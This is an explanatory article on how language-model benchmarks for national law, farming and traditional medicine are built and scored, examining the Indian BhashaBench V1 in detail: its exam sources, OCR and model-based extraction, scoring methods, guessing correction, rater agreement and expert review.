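# Testing language models on national law, local farming and traditional medicine: how the benchmarks are built and what they measure

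## What is being tested when a model is asked about one country's law, farming or medicine?

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of questions with accepted answers, together with a rule for turning the model's replies into a score. Many of the best-known benchmarks are in English, and several of the multilingual ones are translations from English. Research groups in India, China, Japan, Thailand, Poland and elsewhere have built benchmarks about their own laws, crops and medical traditions, mostly out of national examinations. Three invented questions show how this material differs from general knowledge:

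1. At what age may a man marry?
2. In which month should a farmer sow wheat?
3. What does the spleen do?

A question about law, farming or medicine can have more than one right answer, depending on the place or the medical tradition. The minimum age at which a man can marry is 21 in India, 22 in China and 18 in Japan. Farmers in Ludhiana, on the Punjab plain, sow wheat around November, while farmers in Lahaul and Spiti, a Himalayan district of India that is under snow all winter, sow it in spring. A hospital physician will say that the spleen filters the blood and removes worn-out red cells, while a practitioner of traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) will say that it governs digestion, turning food into nourishment and moving it through the body.

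The marriage and wheat questions test country-specific knowledge, where the correct answer depends on a particular country's laws, institutions or conditions. For farming, the relevant area is often smaller than a country, as the two Indian districts show. The spleen question tests culturally specific knowledge, where the correct answer depends on the practice or texts of a particular community or tradition. A TCM practitioner in Kuala Lumpur gives the same answer as one in Shanghai, whereas Chinese marriage law applies only in China. A question in Hindi about the boiling point of water tests general knowledge in a local language, and a model that gets it wrong in Hindi but right in English has a problem with Hindi.

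*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 220,000 examination questions from 86 countries, classifies questions more finely, using four categories. A question is region-agnostic if its answer is the same everywhere, and region-conditional if its answer differs from place to place, as with voting ages or civil procedure. The other two categories cover questions about a place that have one fixed answer. Such a question is region-anchored if major English-language reference works document the fact, and region-embedded if a person would normally need local-language or specialist sources to find it, as with folk practices. The marriage question is plainly region-conditional. The spleen question fits the scheme awkwardly, because its answer depends on the tradition rather than the place.

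The language of a legal question is not enough to determine the right answer, because English, Spanish and Arabic are each used in many legal systems. Questions copied from exams add slightly to this problem. A candidate taking an Indian law exam knows which country's law it covers, so a question may refer only to "the Act". A model given the same question in a benchmark has to infer the country from the wording.

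Local examinations also test knowledge that is not local. For *INCLUDE*, an earlier collection, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) labeled 1,926 examinations from 52 countries and classed 34.4 percent of the questions as region-agnostic, meaning that they required no regional knowledge. Another 18.8 percent concerned laws, regulations or procedures, and 16.4 percent concerned culture or history. The remaining 30.4 percent were in a catch-all group for subjects, such as business practice, where regional context might matter. These shares are rough because the team labeled whole examinations rather than single questions.

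### Items, answer keys and formats

An item is one question in a benchmark, with its options (if any) and its accepted answer. The answer key is the list of accepted answers. A scoring rule turns the model's replies into numbers. The simplest rule gives one point for each reply that matches the key, and the proportion of replies that match is the model's accuracy.

A multiple-choice item offers the correct answer and some wrong ones, which test designers call distractors. The item's difficulty depends as much on its distractors as on its subject. Suppose the marriage question specifies India and offers 18, 20, 21 and 22. A model that picks 22 may have confused Indian law with Chinese law, and one that picks 18 may have defaulted to the most common rule worldwide. The same question would test almost nothing if the options were 3, 21, 60 and 95.

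Multiple choice is popular because the model picks from a short list of options, so no one has to judge whether a freely worded answer means the same as the correct one. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) treats that judgment as the central problem in the field. The same correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also the systems being tested.

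The other main format is the written answer. The benchmark's makers usually supply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading the answer. For a question about a tenant's eviction, a rubric might give 40 points for naming the right statute, 40 for applying it correctly to the facts and 20 for stating the deadline to respond. The grader may be a lawyer or, at far lower cost, a language model that grades another model's answers, called a model grader. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 40.0 percent used multiple choice and 46.4 percent used free responses, with some using both. Model graders appeared in 17.1 percent.

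A test's format affects what its scores can mean. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognize a good answer, which is a separate skill from producing one. A tenant who asks about an eviction, for example, needs the model to produce an answer. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7 percent of the requests in a set of real ChatGPT conversations asked the model to judge or compare things. They also cite educational research finding that multiple-choice questions mostly test the lower levels of learning (recalling, understanding and applying) and that questions requiring analysis are hard to write in this form.

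### How a program reads the model's answer

Even with four options and a key, there are two quite different ways to find out which option a model "chose". A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Log-likelihood scoring uses these probabilities directly. It takes as the model's answer the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write anything. For a question x and an option a made up of tokens a₁ to aₘ, the program adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities,

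log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁),

does the same for every option, and picks the largest sum.

Adding up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens favors short options, since each extra token lowers the sum. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.5 in a two-token option and 0.7 in a six-token option, the total probabilities are 0.25 and about 0.12. The shorter option scores higher even though each of its tokens is less likely. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens reverses the result. Another remedy is to score only the letters A to D, as in *PalmX 2025* (2025), a benchmark on Arabic and Islamic culture.

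The alternative is to have the model write an answer and then extract the letter from the text. This is closer to how people use models, but it introduces errors unrelated to law or farming. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, uses log-likelihood scoring partly because an extraction rule may miss a correct choice inside a conversational sentence, and because random variation in how a model writes can make results hard to repeat. But log-likelihood scoring can overstate a model's ability, since it awards the point if the correct letter is more probable than the other three, even when the model would have written some irrelevant word instead.

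These details can change a score substantially. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running MMLU, a widely used English test covering 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA-65B, a model from 2023, scored 0.637 when it had to write the letter, 0.636 when the program compared the probabilities of the four letters, and 0.488 when the program compared the probabilities of the full option texts. The three prompts also differed slightly. LLaMA-65B scored higher than Falcon-40B with the first two methods but lower with the third. The second and third methods are both log-likelihood scoring, so a paper that reports only "log-likelihood" leaves out an important detail.

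A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) turned each multiple-choice option into a plain statement and checked which statement each of 95 models assigned the highest probability. Accuracy on this measure rose only slowly with model size, but it rose steeply when the models wrote their choice. Ordinary log-likelihood scoring, with the question and options in the prompt, gave results similar to those for written choices.

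Testers mostly cannot choose how to score the strongest commercial models, because several developers do not release the probabilities. Romanou and colleagues therefore had every model in *INCLUDE-2.0* write its answer, and accepted that the score then partly reflects skill at following instructions. Others mix the methods. In *BHASHABENCH V1*, an Indian benchmark, Devane, Nauman and colleagues (2025) score open models by log-likelihood and have commercial models write their answers. When the methods are mixed, a gap of a few points between an open and a commercial model may come from the difference in scoring.

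### Correcting for chance

A model that knows nothing and guesses among four options will still get about 25 percent right. The standard correction is

corrected score = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is accuracy and c the chance level. An accuracy of 70 percent on four-option items becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. The formula follows from a simple picture. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the expression above. When options vary in number, testers can apply the correction item by item, as in *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts.

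If every item has the same number of options and every model answers all the items, the correction for guessing doesn't change how the models rank. It does make it easier to see how far a score is above chance. With four options per item, accuracies of 40 and 55 percent become 20 and 40 percent after correction, so the second model is twice as far above chance as the first.

Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, a teaching text for examiners, warns against reading the corrected score as the share of the material that a test-taker knows, because few test-takers either know an answer or guess blindly. Someone who can rule out one of four options on each of 15 items, and guesses among the rest, will on average get 5 right and 10 wrong. The older form of the correction, right answers minus wrong answers divided by (options − 1), gives this person 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7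 points, even though they knew none of the answers. A model that can rule out the Chinese marriage age without knowing the Indian one gains in the same way.

Examiners can also change the scoring rule by deducting marks for wrong answers and letting candidates leave items blank. *Check The Scoreboard (2026)* tested six scoring schemes from education on 31 models. Penalties for wrong answers barely changed the ranking. Schemes in which the model had to eliminate wrong options, or keep answering until it was right, changed the ranking more than rewording the ordinary instructions did. Plain accuracy therefore misses some real differences between models.

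The same arithmetic appears in a different place, the checking of the items themselves. Benchmark makers often report expert validation, a review of items and answer keys by people qualified in the subject, and sometimes a cultural-context review, which checks whether items fit local practice, usage and language. If two reviewers work separately, one can ask how often they agree, but some of that agreement will be luck. Suppose two agronomists judge the same 100 items:

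| | Reviewer B: sound | Reviewer B: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: sound | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Reviewer A: flawed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 items, a raw agreement of 0.80. But each of them calls 80 percent of items sound. If they handed out these verdicts at random, both would say "sound" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the items and both would say "flawed" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, is then

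(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Reliability of Ayurvedic Diagnosis for Knee Osteoarthritis Patients*, a study of how much practitioners of India's Ayurvedic medicine agree on a diagnosis, uses a scale that labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", which includes 0.375.

The low figure reflects real disagreement about which items are flawed. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend looking at agreement on each verdict separately. The two agronomists each rejected 20 items but had only 10 of these in common, so their agreement is 0.50 on flawed items, which the review is meant to find, and 0.875 on sound ones.

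Kappa can also mislead. When nearly all verdicts are the same, chance agreement is so high that kappa can be close to zero even if raters almost always agree. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports one item with 97 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.027. The number of categories matters too. When Romanou and colleagues compared human labels with a model's labels for their four kinds of regional knowledge, raw agreement was 0.760, lower than the agronomists' 0.80, yet kappa was 0.676, because chance matches are less likely with four labels. Kappa also has several versions. The calculation above uses Cohen's, but a version that sets chance agreement at one half for any two-way choice would give the agronomists 0.60. A kappa is hard to interpret when a paper reports neither the version nor the underlying counts.

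### What a score is evidence for

Nobody can observe competence in Indian law directly, in a person or in a model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)* calls such a quantity a construct, a term from social science. The field of model evaluation has also adopted social scientists' vocabulary for judging tests. A bar examination, which a person must pass before practicing as a lawyer, illustrates the four terms that matter most here.

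| Term | Definition | For a bar examination |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The degree to which a score supports claims about the ability that the test's makers say it measures | A pass is good evidence that the candidate can do a lawyer's work |
| Content validity | Whether the items cover all the important parts of that ability | The papers include drafting and advising clients as well as rules of law |
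| Discriminant validity | Whether the score reflects that ability and not some other one, such as command of a language | A good lawyer who reads slowly does not fail for that reason |
| Predictive validity | Whether the score predicts performance in real use | Candidates with higher marks go on to make fewer mistakes in their cases |

Construct validity is the broad term, and the other three are kinds of evidence for it. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4 percent of the articles gave any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers also show how an exam written for people can mislead when it is used to test a model. In a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how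 it handles large numbers. Examiners in law, farming and medicine presumably make similar adjustments, such as trimming the facts to fit a three-hour sitting.

Discriminant validity is the hardest of the four to establish from published scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did. One test of social bias produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. The study left out languages in non-Latin scripts, so it covers no benchmark in Hindi or Chinese, but the same problem could arise there. If a Chinese law benchmark and a TCM benchmark rank models in the same order, both may be measuring general ability or command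 of Chinese. Developers who collect more Chinese text may also have improved their models in both subjects. The rankings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The last term to define is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on text from the web and seldom disclose all of it, so outsiders can rarely rule contamination out. Balepur and colleagues cite a finding that 45 percent of the test items in one reading benchmark were in the training data of GPT-3, a model from 2020. National examinations are especially exposed, since examining bodies often publish past papers with answer keys and tutoring sites copy them. Training on the law itself is not contamination. A model that has learned only that the answer to question 47 is C cannot use that to help a client who plans to marry next month, but a model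 that learned the marriage age from the statute can, because it has the knowledge the item is meant to test.

A model may never have seen a particular exam question and still have absorbed thousands like it, with their favorite topics, stock phrasings and typical distractors. Examiners accept a person's marks as a sign of competence largely because few people could pass by memorizing past papers. Most people who can answer 200 questions on criminal procedure had to learn the subject to do it. That reasoning depends on the limits of human memory, which do not apply to a language model. The central question about all these benchmarks is therefore whether a high score shows competence that someone could use in a court, a field or a clinic, or only recall of examination material.

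## How are national examinations turned into a benchmark?

BhashaBench V1, an Indian benchmark that Devane and colleagues released in October 2025, is a good example of how exam papers become scores, because its makers published the prompts they used. It has 74,166 items, 52,494 in English and 21,672 in Hindi, on law, finance, agriculture and Ayurveda. The makers work at BharatGen, an Indian consortium that includes the technology institute IIT Bombay. BharatGen also publishes language models, some of them specialized in Ayurveda, law or finance, and tests its own models on the benchmark.

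| Field | English items | Hindi items | Total | Labeled easy | Labeled hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 17,047 | 7,318 | 24,365 | 57% | 4% |
| Finance | 13,451 | 5,982 | 19,433 | 37% | 15% |
| Agriculture | 12,648 | 2,757 | 15,405 | 44% | 11% |
| Ayurveda | 9,348 | 5,615 | 14,963 | 53% | 5% |

### Choosing the papers

Exam papers spare benchmark builders most of the expensive work, because specialists have already written the questions, the examining body has published a key, and a few dozen exams cover whole syllabuses. Devane and colleagues add that state exams include local practices and topics that national papers often leave out. They also argue that people sit these exams to get into a course or a career, so the questions should reflect knowledge that practitioners need. This second argument is weaker, because an exam that has to rank thousands of applicants for a limited number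 of places needs questions that separate them, and questions about obscure facts can do that as well as questions about useful ones.

The team counts more than 40 types of examination, and its list of sources names nearly 90 tests, dated from 1995 to 2025. The law papers include the national bar examination, recruitment exams for judges in Delhi and eleven states, and entrance tests for law schools. The agriculture papers range from university entrance tests to exams for the field officers banks employ to deal with farmers. Each answer key records what the examiners accepted at the time, so an answer in an old law paper can be out of date because Parliament has since changed the law.

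The sources for Ayurveda are hard to trace. The list names only one specifically Ayurvedic exam, an entrance test for postgraduate courses, with papers from 2022 to 2025. That test would have needed more than 3,700 questions a year to supply all 14,963 items. The rest presumably came from entries that name no subject, such as "University-specific (varies)". BharatGen's *BhashaBench-Ayur* page on the Indian government's data portal puts the number of Ayurvedic exams at more than 50, which is hard to reconcile with the count of "over 40" for all four fields together.

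One finance entry covers several years of exam papers from "ICMAB", the usual abbreviation for Bangladesh's institute of cost and management accountants. If the papers are from there, a small part of this Indian benchmark tests another country's professional syllabus.

### From scanned page to item

Most of the papers existed only as PDF files, so the team first converted the page images to text with a text-recognition program called Surya. It cited earlier published tests in which Surya's output matched the true text by 98.1 percent for English and 98.9 percent for Hindi, compared with 88.0 percent overall for an older program, Tesseract. The error rate on these particular exam papers is unknown. Even at 98 percent, a 250-character question would contain about five wrong characters on average. One wrong digit can change which section of a criminal code a question refers to, or the dose of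 a pesticide.

The team then gave the raw text to GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. The model had to find where each question began and ended, separate the options, match each question to the answer key and write everything as a structured record. Each field had its own prompt, which listed typical misreadings to repair. For example, "Uiea" should become "urea", and "Harithki" should become "Haritaki", a fruit used in Ayurvedic medicine. In the law prompt, "Evidenc3 Act 187" becomes "Evidence Act 1872". The damaged text is missing the last digit of the year, so the model has to supply it using information about Indian law from its training.

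The prompts for agriculture and Ayurveda go much further than fixing spelling. The model is told not to skip any question and to "create synthetic placeholders" if the options are unreadable. A sample record in the agriculture prompt shows what could go wrong. A farmer applies 120 kg of nitrogen per hectare to wheat as urea, and the question is how much urea this takes. The options are 120, 261, 300 and 520 kg, and the answer is 261 because urea is about 46 percent nitrogen.

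If the scan has destroyed the wrong option "300 kg" and GPT-OSS-120B fills the gap with something plainly artificial, a guesser has three plausible options left, and the chance of guessing correctly rises from 25 to 33 percent. This barely affects the average score. If 3 percent of items had one useless distractor, a model that guessed at every item would gain a quarter of a percentage point. If the scan has instead destroyed the correct option, "261 kg", then either the item has no correct option or GPT-OSS-120B has worked out the answer and written it in.

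The same problem can affect the answer key. The prompts tell the model to look first for explicit marks and answer lists, then for clues in the formatting and, as a last resort, to use "pattern analysis". The law prompt adds that the model should "cross-reference with legal principles if needed" and should never leave an answer blank if there is any indication of one. When the model relies on patterns or legal principles, the key may record its opinion instead of the examiners'.

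A wrong key costs good models more than weak ones. If a share e of the items has a wrong key, and the errors fall evenly on the three other options, a model whose true accuracy is p will score

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e/3.

If 5 percent of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers 80 percent of the questions correctly scores about 76 percent. Keys written by GPT-OSS-120B can also inflate that model's own score, because Devane and colleagues later tested it on the finished benchmark, where it scored 68.38 percent in law. If 5 percent of the law keys were its own answers and it repeated them, it would gain about 1.6 points from those items. Every other model would be scored on those items by whether it agreed with GPT-OSS-120B.

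Nobody outside the team knows how many items this affected. The published results rule out a very large advantage for GPT-OSS-120B, since GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B both beat it in law, agriculture and Ayurveda.

The law prompt also includes quality checks that conflict with its instruction never to skip anything. The model must drop a question if it can't recover four coherent options, if no answer follows logically from them, or if the legal content seems wrong. These checks probably remove many bad questions, but they could also remove sound ones that GPT-OSS-120B found confusing, which it would have been most likely to get wrong. If an exam question has five options, the prompt allows the model to merge "the weakest two", which changes the examiners' question.

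Another rule requires the model to copy any shared passage or case in full into each question that depends on it. This is sensible because a benchmark presents items one at a time, but the copied text can give away the answer. The sample record asks which of four principles is not part of the "basic structure" of India's constitution, and the answer is parliamentary supremacy. The question is preceded by a summary of the Supreme Court's 1973 judgment in the Kesavananda Bharati case, which explains that Parliament may not amend the constitution so as to destroy its basic features. Anyone who reads the summary can work out the answer. The examiners intended this if the summary was on the exam paper, but if the model added it, the question now tests reading comprehension instead of knowledge of constitutional law.

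### Filters, labels and the manual check

After extraction, the team removed questions that relied on images or had more than four options, checked the language of each item, and looked for duplicates, including questions with similar meanings. A text-only test has to leave out images, but in agriculture this means it can't test whether a model recognizes a pest or a diseased leaf by sight, which is part of the job. None of these steps checks for invented options or doubtful answer keys.

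GPT-OSS-120B also did much of the labeling. About 30 percent of the questions lacked a subdomain label, such as soil science or family law, so the model assigned one from a list, and subject experts helped refine the results. It also labeled each question's format and rated its difficulty as easy, medium or hard, guided by a few hand-picked examples. These ratings are the model's estimates of how hard each question looks, whereas examiners usually measure difficulty by the share of candidates who answer correctly.

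The Ayurveda scores give no sign that GPT-OSS-120B, which labeled the questions by difficulty, rated as easy whatever it could answer itself. Its score fell from 60.62 percent on the easy questions to 41.28 percent on the hard ones. GPT-4o, which had no part in the labeling, fell from 66.4 to 47.09 percent, the same drop of 19.3 points. So the questions labeled hard are also harder for GPT-4o, though this does not show that Indian students would find them harder.

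There is no usable breakdown of the law scores by difficulty, because the published law columns exactly repeat the agriculture columns. Weighting GPT-4o's scores at the three difficulty levels by the number of agriculture questions at each level gives 73.5 percent, exactly its agriculture average, so the repeated figures are for agriculture and the law figures are missing. Devane and colleagues also make a smaller error when they write that Ayurveda has the highest proportion of easy questions, at 53 percent, since law has 57 percent by their own counts.

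The team reports that, in the last step, experts manually reviewed every extracted item and the team corrected those they had marked as bad or neutral. The review guidelines told the experts to compare each answer with the original exam paper. They should therefore notice an invented option, a shifted answer letter or a misread section number, but they never see questions that the law prompt discarded. The comparison also doesn't catch answers that were wrong in the examiners' own key or have since gone out of date, because the extracted answer still matches the original.

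The prompts require the model to mark damaged questions with the word "INCOMPLETE" and repaired options with the note "OCR: truncated". BharatGen offers the Ayurveda items for download under an open license, so anyone can easily search them for leftover tags. A tag left in an option would also be a hint, because it would make that option look different from the other three.

### Scores by field

Devane and colleagues tested at least 29 models without worked examples. The table shows the percent accuracy of some of the larger models, followed in parentheses by the score corrected for guessing. The results date from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

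| Model | Law | Agriculture | Ayurveda | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 (68.9) | 72.7 (63.6) | 58.2 (44.3) | 61.4 (48.6) |
| GPT-4o | 76.5 (68.7) | 73.5 (64.7) | 59.7 (46.3) | 55.0 (40.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.4 (57.8) | 69.4 (59.2) | 52.8 (37.0) | 71.1 (61.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5 (48.6) | 59.7 (46.3) | 46.0 (28.0) | 61.5 (48.6) |
| Gemma-2-27B (base) | 61.0 (48.0) | 58.1 (44.2) | 47.5 (30.0) | 45.8 (27.7) |

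The correction widens the differences between fields. For example, GPT-4o scored 17 points higher in law than in Ayurveda before the correction and 22 points higher after it. All five models did worse in Ayurveda than in law or agriculture, and most did better in English than in Hindi.

These models may have scored higher on Indian law than on Ayurveda because they knew law much better, but the exams also had different purposes. Many of the law papers are entrance tests for people who have not yet studied law, and 1,756 of the law items are on "General Academic Subjects". The one exam that the team names for Ayurveda selects graduates for postgraduate training. A model that knew both fields equally well could still score lower on the harder set of papers.

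Finance has an outsized effect on the overall ranking. Qwen3-235B has the best average over the four fields, 67.25 percent, ahead of GPT-4o at 66.18. Without finance, GPT-4o leads by 69.9 to 69.2. More than half of the finance items (10,531 of 19,433) are in the two categories "Problem Solving" and "Mathematics for Finance". GPT-4o was told to reply with only a letter and no explanation, which is a severe handicap in arithmetic for a model that does its working in the text it writes. In the problem-solving category, it scored 43 percent and GPT-OSS-120B scored 64 percent. Devane and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS-120B's lead in finance to its training in mathematics, but the ban on showing working could explain part of it.

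Chance variation is small for whole fields but larger for the finer categories. With 24,365 law items, a score near 76 percent has a margin of about half a point either way. According to the abstract, the models are notably weak on human rights, but the benchmark has only 19 items on that subject, so a single answer changes the score by more than five points.

The guessing correction assumes that a model with no knowledge scores 25 percent. This is the natural figure for every format because, according to the paper's appendix, all questions were presented to the models with four lettered options. However, Devane and colleagues list different chance levels for different formats on the project's web page, including 50 percent for assertion items and zero for fill-in-the-blank items.

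The assertion items in agriculture show that even this figure can be wrong. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model must judge whether each is true and whether the reason explains the claim. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-270M, a tiny model that scores close to chance almost everywhere else, got 47.7 percent of the 648 items right. The base version of Gemma-2-27B, a hundred times larger, got 37.0 percent. This is probably because Indian exams tend to print the same four options in the same order for every such question. If "both are true and the reason is correct" comes first and is right about half the time, a model that usually answers A will do well without understanding the questions. Assertion items make up less than 2 percent of the benchmark, so they barely affect the averages, but a score on this format alone means very little.

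### How far the ranking depends on the scoring

The team scored open models by log-likelihood and had commercial models write their answers, but the paper leaves several details unclear. For open models, it describes choosing the "answer string" with the highest probability, which might mean the letter or the full text of the option. The template in the appendix would suit letters, since it lists four lettered choices and ends with "Answer:". Hugging Face's comparison showed that whether letters or full text are scored can matter a great deal. For commercial models, the main text describes a prompt requesting a structured record, while the prompt in the appendix requests a single letter. The paper also does not state which method it used for very large open models such as GPT-OSS-120B, which are expensive to run on one's own machines.

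The clearest sign that the method affects the scores is in pairs of models from the same family. A base model has only learned to continue text. Its instruction-tuned version has had further training to answer requests in a conversation. These are their averages over the four fields:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 53.1 | 44.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7 | 35.8 |
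| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.7 | 35.1 |

The prompt format, rather than a loss of knowledge, probably explains why Gemma-2-27B scored 8.5 points lower on Indian law, farming, finance and medicine after being tuned for conversation. The team kept the default settings of its evaluation program, which send the question as plain text, without the markers that identify a user's message to a tuned model. The program then checks which continuations the model rates as likely after the word "Answer:". A base model can continue this text as it would an ordinary exam sheet, but a tuned model may give more probability to some other way of beginning its reply.

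The explanation doesn't fit the Llama models, which improved with tuning under the same conditions. Further training can also damage a model's knowledge. Scoring the tuned Gemma both ways on the same items would test the explanation, but Devane and colleagues report no such comparison for any model.

The same doubt applies to the team's comparison of two models from one family. GPT-OSS-20B scored 35.7 percent in finance and GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.1 percent, a difference the team attributes to size. But OpenAI trained both models to reason in writing before they answer. The team may have scored the smaller model by log-likelihood and let the larger one write out its reasoning. If so, much of the 35-point gap could come from the difference in scoring method.

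Which method gives a higher score depends on the model and the task. Li (2026), in *AgriJev*, trained two versions of Qwen3.5 at each of four sizes on agricultural questions, one to score the options directly and one to write the answer. Averaged over 17 tests, the two versions were within a point of each other at the three smaller sizes, but at the largest size direct scoring led by 75.4 to 71.7 percent. On one seed-science test, direct scoring led by 75.5 to 40.0 percent, largely because 236 of the 808 written answers were not valid options and counted as wrong. Li notes that the two versions also differed in their prompts and training, so the gaps do not reflect the scoring method alone.

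The average scores of the top three models on BhashaBench differ by less than two points, so their order is not informative. The gap between GPT-4o and the many small models near 30 percent is too large for the scoring to explain. In the middle of the ranking, where a tuned model with 27 billion parameters scores below a base model with 9 billion, the order at least partly reflects how well each model handles an unfamiliar format.

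*AyurParam* (Gorugantu, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) describes a BharatGen model with 2.9 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned on about 4.75 million Ayurvedic questions and answers, most of them generated by Qwen3-235B from digitized books. The model scored 39.97 percent on the Ayurveda items, or 20 percent after correction for guessing. The team presents this as competitive with much larger models, including the tuned Gemma-2-27B, which scored 37.99 percent. The comparison omits the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which scored 47.53 percent.

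The three scores that Gorugantu and colleagues report for AyurParam (41.12 percent in English, 38.04 in Hindi and 39.97 overall) are identical to those in the BhashaBench paper for "Param-1", the general model from which AyurParam was made. Two different models are unlikely to match to two decimal places on all three scores, so the "Param-1" row probably has the wrong name. BharatGen also has specialized models for the other fields. If the rest of the row contains their scores, the "Param-1" average of 34.69 percent combines the results of several models.

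### What the makers concede, and what has happened since

Devane and colleagues list several limitations. The benchmark covers only English and Hindi, while India has 22 official languages, and farming terms, legal vocabulary and the names of medicines vary between regions. Structured exam questions may miss the kind of reasoning that complex real cases require. Exams also reflect the outlook of the institutions that set them and favor formal education over knowledge gained by experience, a serious problem in farming and traditional medicine. They reply that covering more than 90 subdomains "mitigates this bias significantly". Covering many subdomains helps offset the peculiar views of any one examining body, but it does not correct a bias shared by all written exams, which include no questions from farmers who have never sat one.

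*IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), another project with BharatGen authors, begins to fill the language gap with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 11 less-resourced languages, from Gujarati to Santali. The best model, Gemini 2.5, averaged 58 percent, and GPT-5 averaged 45 percent. These scores can't replace results on BhashaBench, which has different questions in different languages.

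Scores on BhashaBench for the models of 2026 appear not to have been published, so it is unknown whether the gap between law and Ayurveda has closed as models improved. One reason for the missing scores may be that Indian developers have no shared test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that they report results on largely different benchmarks, that most of the figures come from the developers themselves, and that no benchmark for Indian languages has become a common standard.

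Future scores will also need more careful interpretation, because test items have started to appear in training data. Li trained the AgriJev models on 12,242 of the 12,648 English agriculture items in BhashaBench, disclosed this, and excluded the benchmark from the evaluation because of the overlap.

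## What do expert validation and cultural review check?

Experts who validate a benchmark may check that the answer key matches the original exam paper, that the answer is true, that it is still current, that the item fits local practice, or that the wording is natural. An item can pass one of these checks and fail the other four.

Suppose an Indian state exam from 2014 contained this invented question, a variant of the earlier urea example. A farmer on unirrigated hill land gives wheat 120 kg of nitrogen per hectare. How many bags of urea does this take? The options are 2.4, 4.2, 5.2 and 6.4, and the examiners' key gives 2.4. A benchmark then copies the question and the key exactly.

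| Check | What the reviewer asks | Result for the urea item |
|---|---|---|
| Source match | Is this the answer in the examiners' key? | Passes, because the printed key is 2.4 |
| Truth | Was the answer right when the examiners set it? | Fails. They divided 120 by 50, the weight of a bag in kilograms, and forgot that urea is only 46 percent nitrogen. The right answer was 5.2 |
| Currency | Is the answer right today? | Fails. India changed to 45 kg bags in 2018, so the answer is now 5.8, which is not an option |
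| Local fit | Does the item describe what people there do? | Fails. The dose suits irrigated wheat, and farmers on unirrigated land use far less |
| Natural wording | Would a native speaker put it this way? | Fails. The Hindi version translates "plants" with the word for factories |

These checks need different reviewers. Anyone with the exam paper can confirm that an item matches its source. An agronomist would notice the arithmetic error, and someone who buys fertilizer would know the size of the bag. A hill farmer would question the dose, and any Hindi speaker would see that "factories" is the wrong word. If a paper reports only that "experts" reviewed the items, readers can't tell which kinds of error those experts could have found.

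### Faithful to the exam paper, or true?

Most of the six general instructions that Devane and colleagues gave the reviewers of BhashaBench V1 concern the source match. Besides comparing each key with the exam paper, reviewers had to keep the original meaning and leave numbers, dates and technical terms unchanged. Each field then had one instruction of its own:

- In agriculture, reviewers verified crop names, farming practices and regional knowledge.
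- In law, they made sure that terms, statutes, case references and procedures were precise and right for the jurisdiction.
- In finance, they preserved the accuracy of calculations, formulas, market terms and regulatory requirements.
- In Ayurveda, they checked medicinal terms, herb names, therapies and references to traditional knowledge.

The field instructions partly cover truth and local fit, but they can conflict with the general instructions. A reviewer of the urea item would have to verify the farming knowledge, which means rejecting 2.4, but also stay faithful to the exam paper and leave its numbers unchanged. Devane and colleagues do not explain what a reviewer should do when the examiners were wrong. No instruction requires reviewers to check whether an answer is still current.

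A chart shows the split between good, neutral and bad items, but the team does not define these labels or give counts in the text. Readers can't tell from the text how many items needed repair, or whether a "bad" item had a wrong answer key or only a misspelled herb name.

The number of items suggests that the review was quick. At one minute per item, 74,166 items would take one person about 1,240 hours, or 31 working weeks. In a minute, a reviewer can compare an answer letter with the printed key, but can rarely find out whether a court has since overturned the rule.

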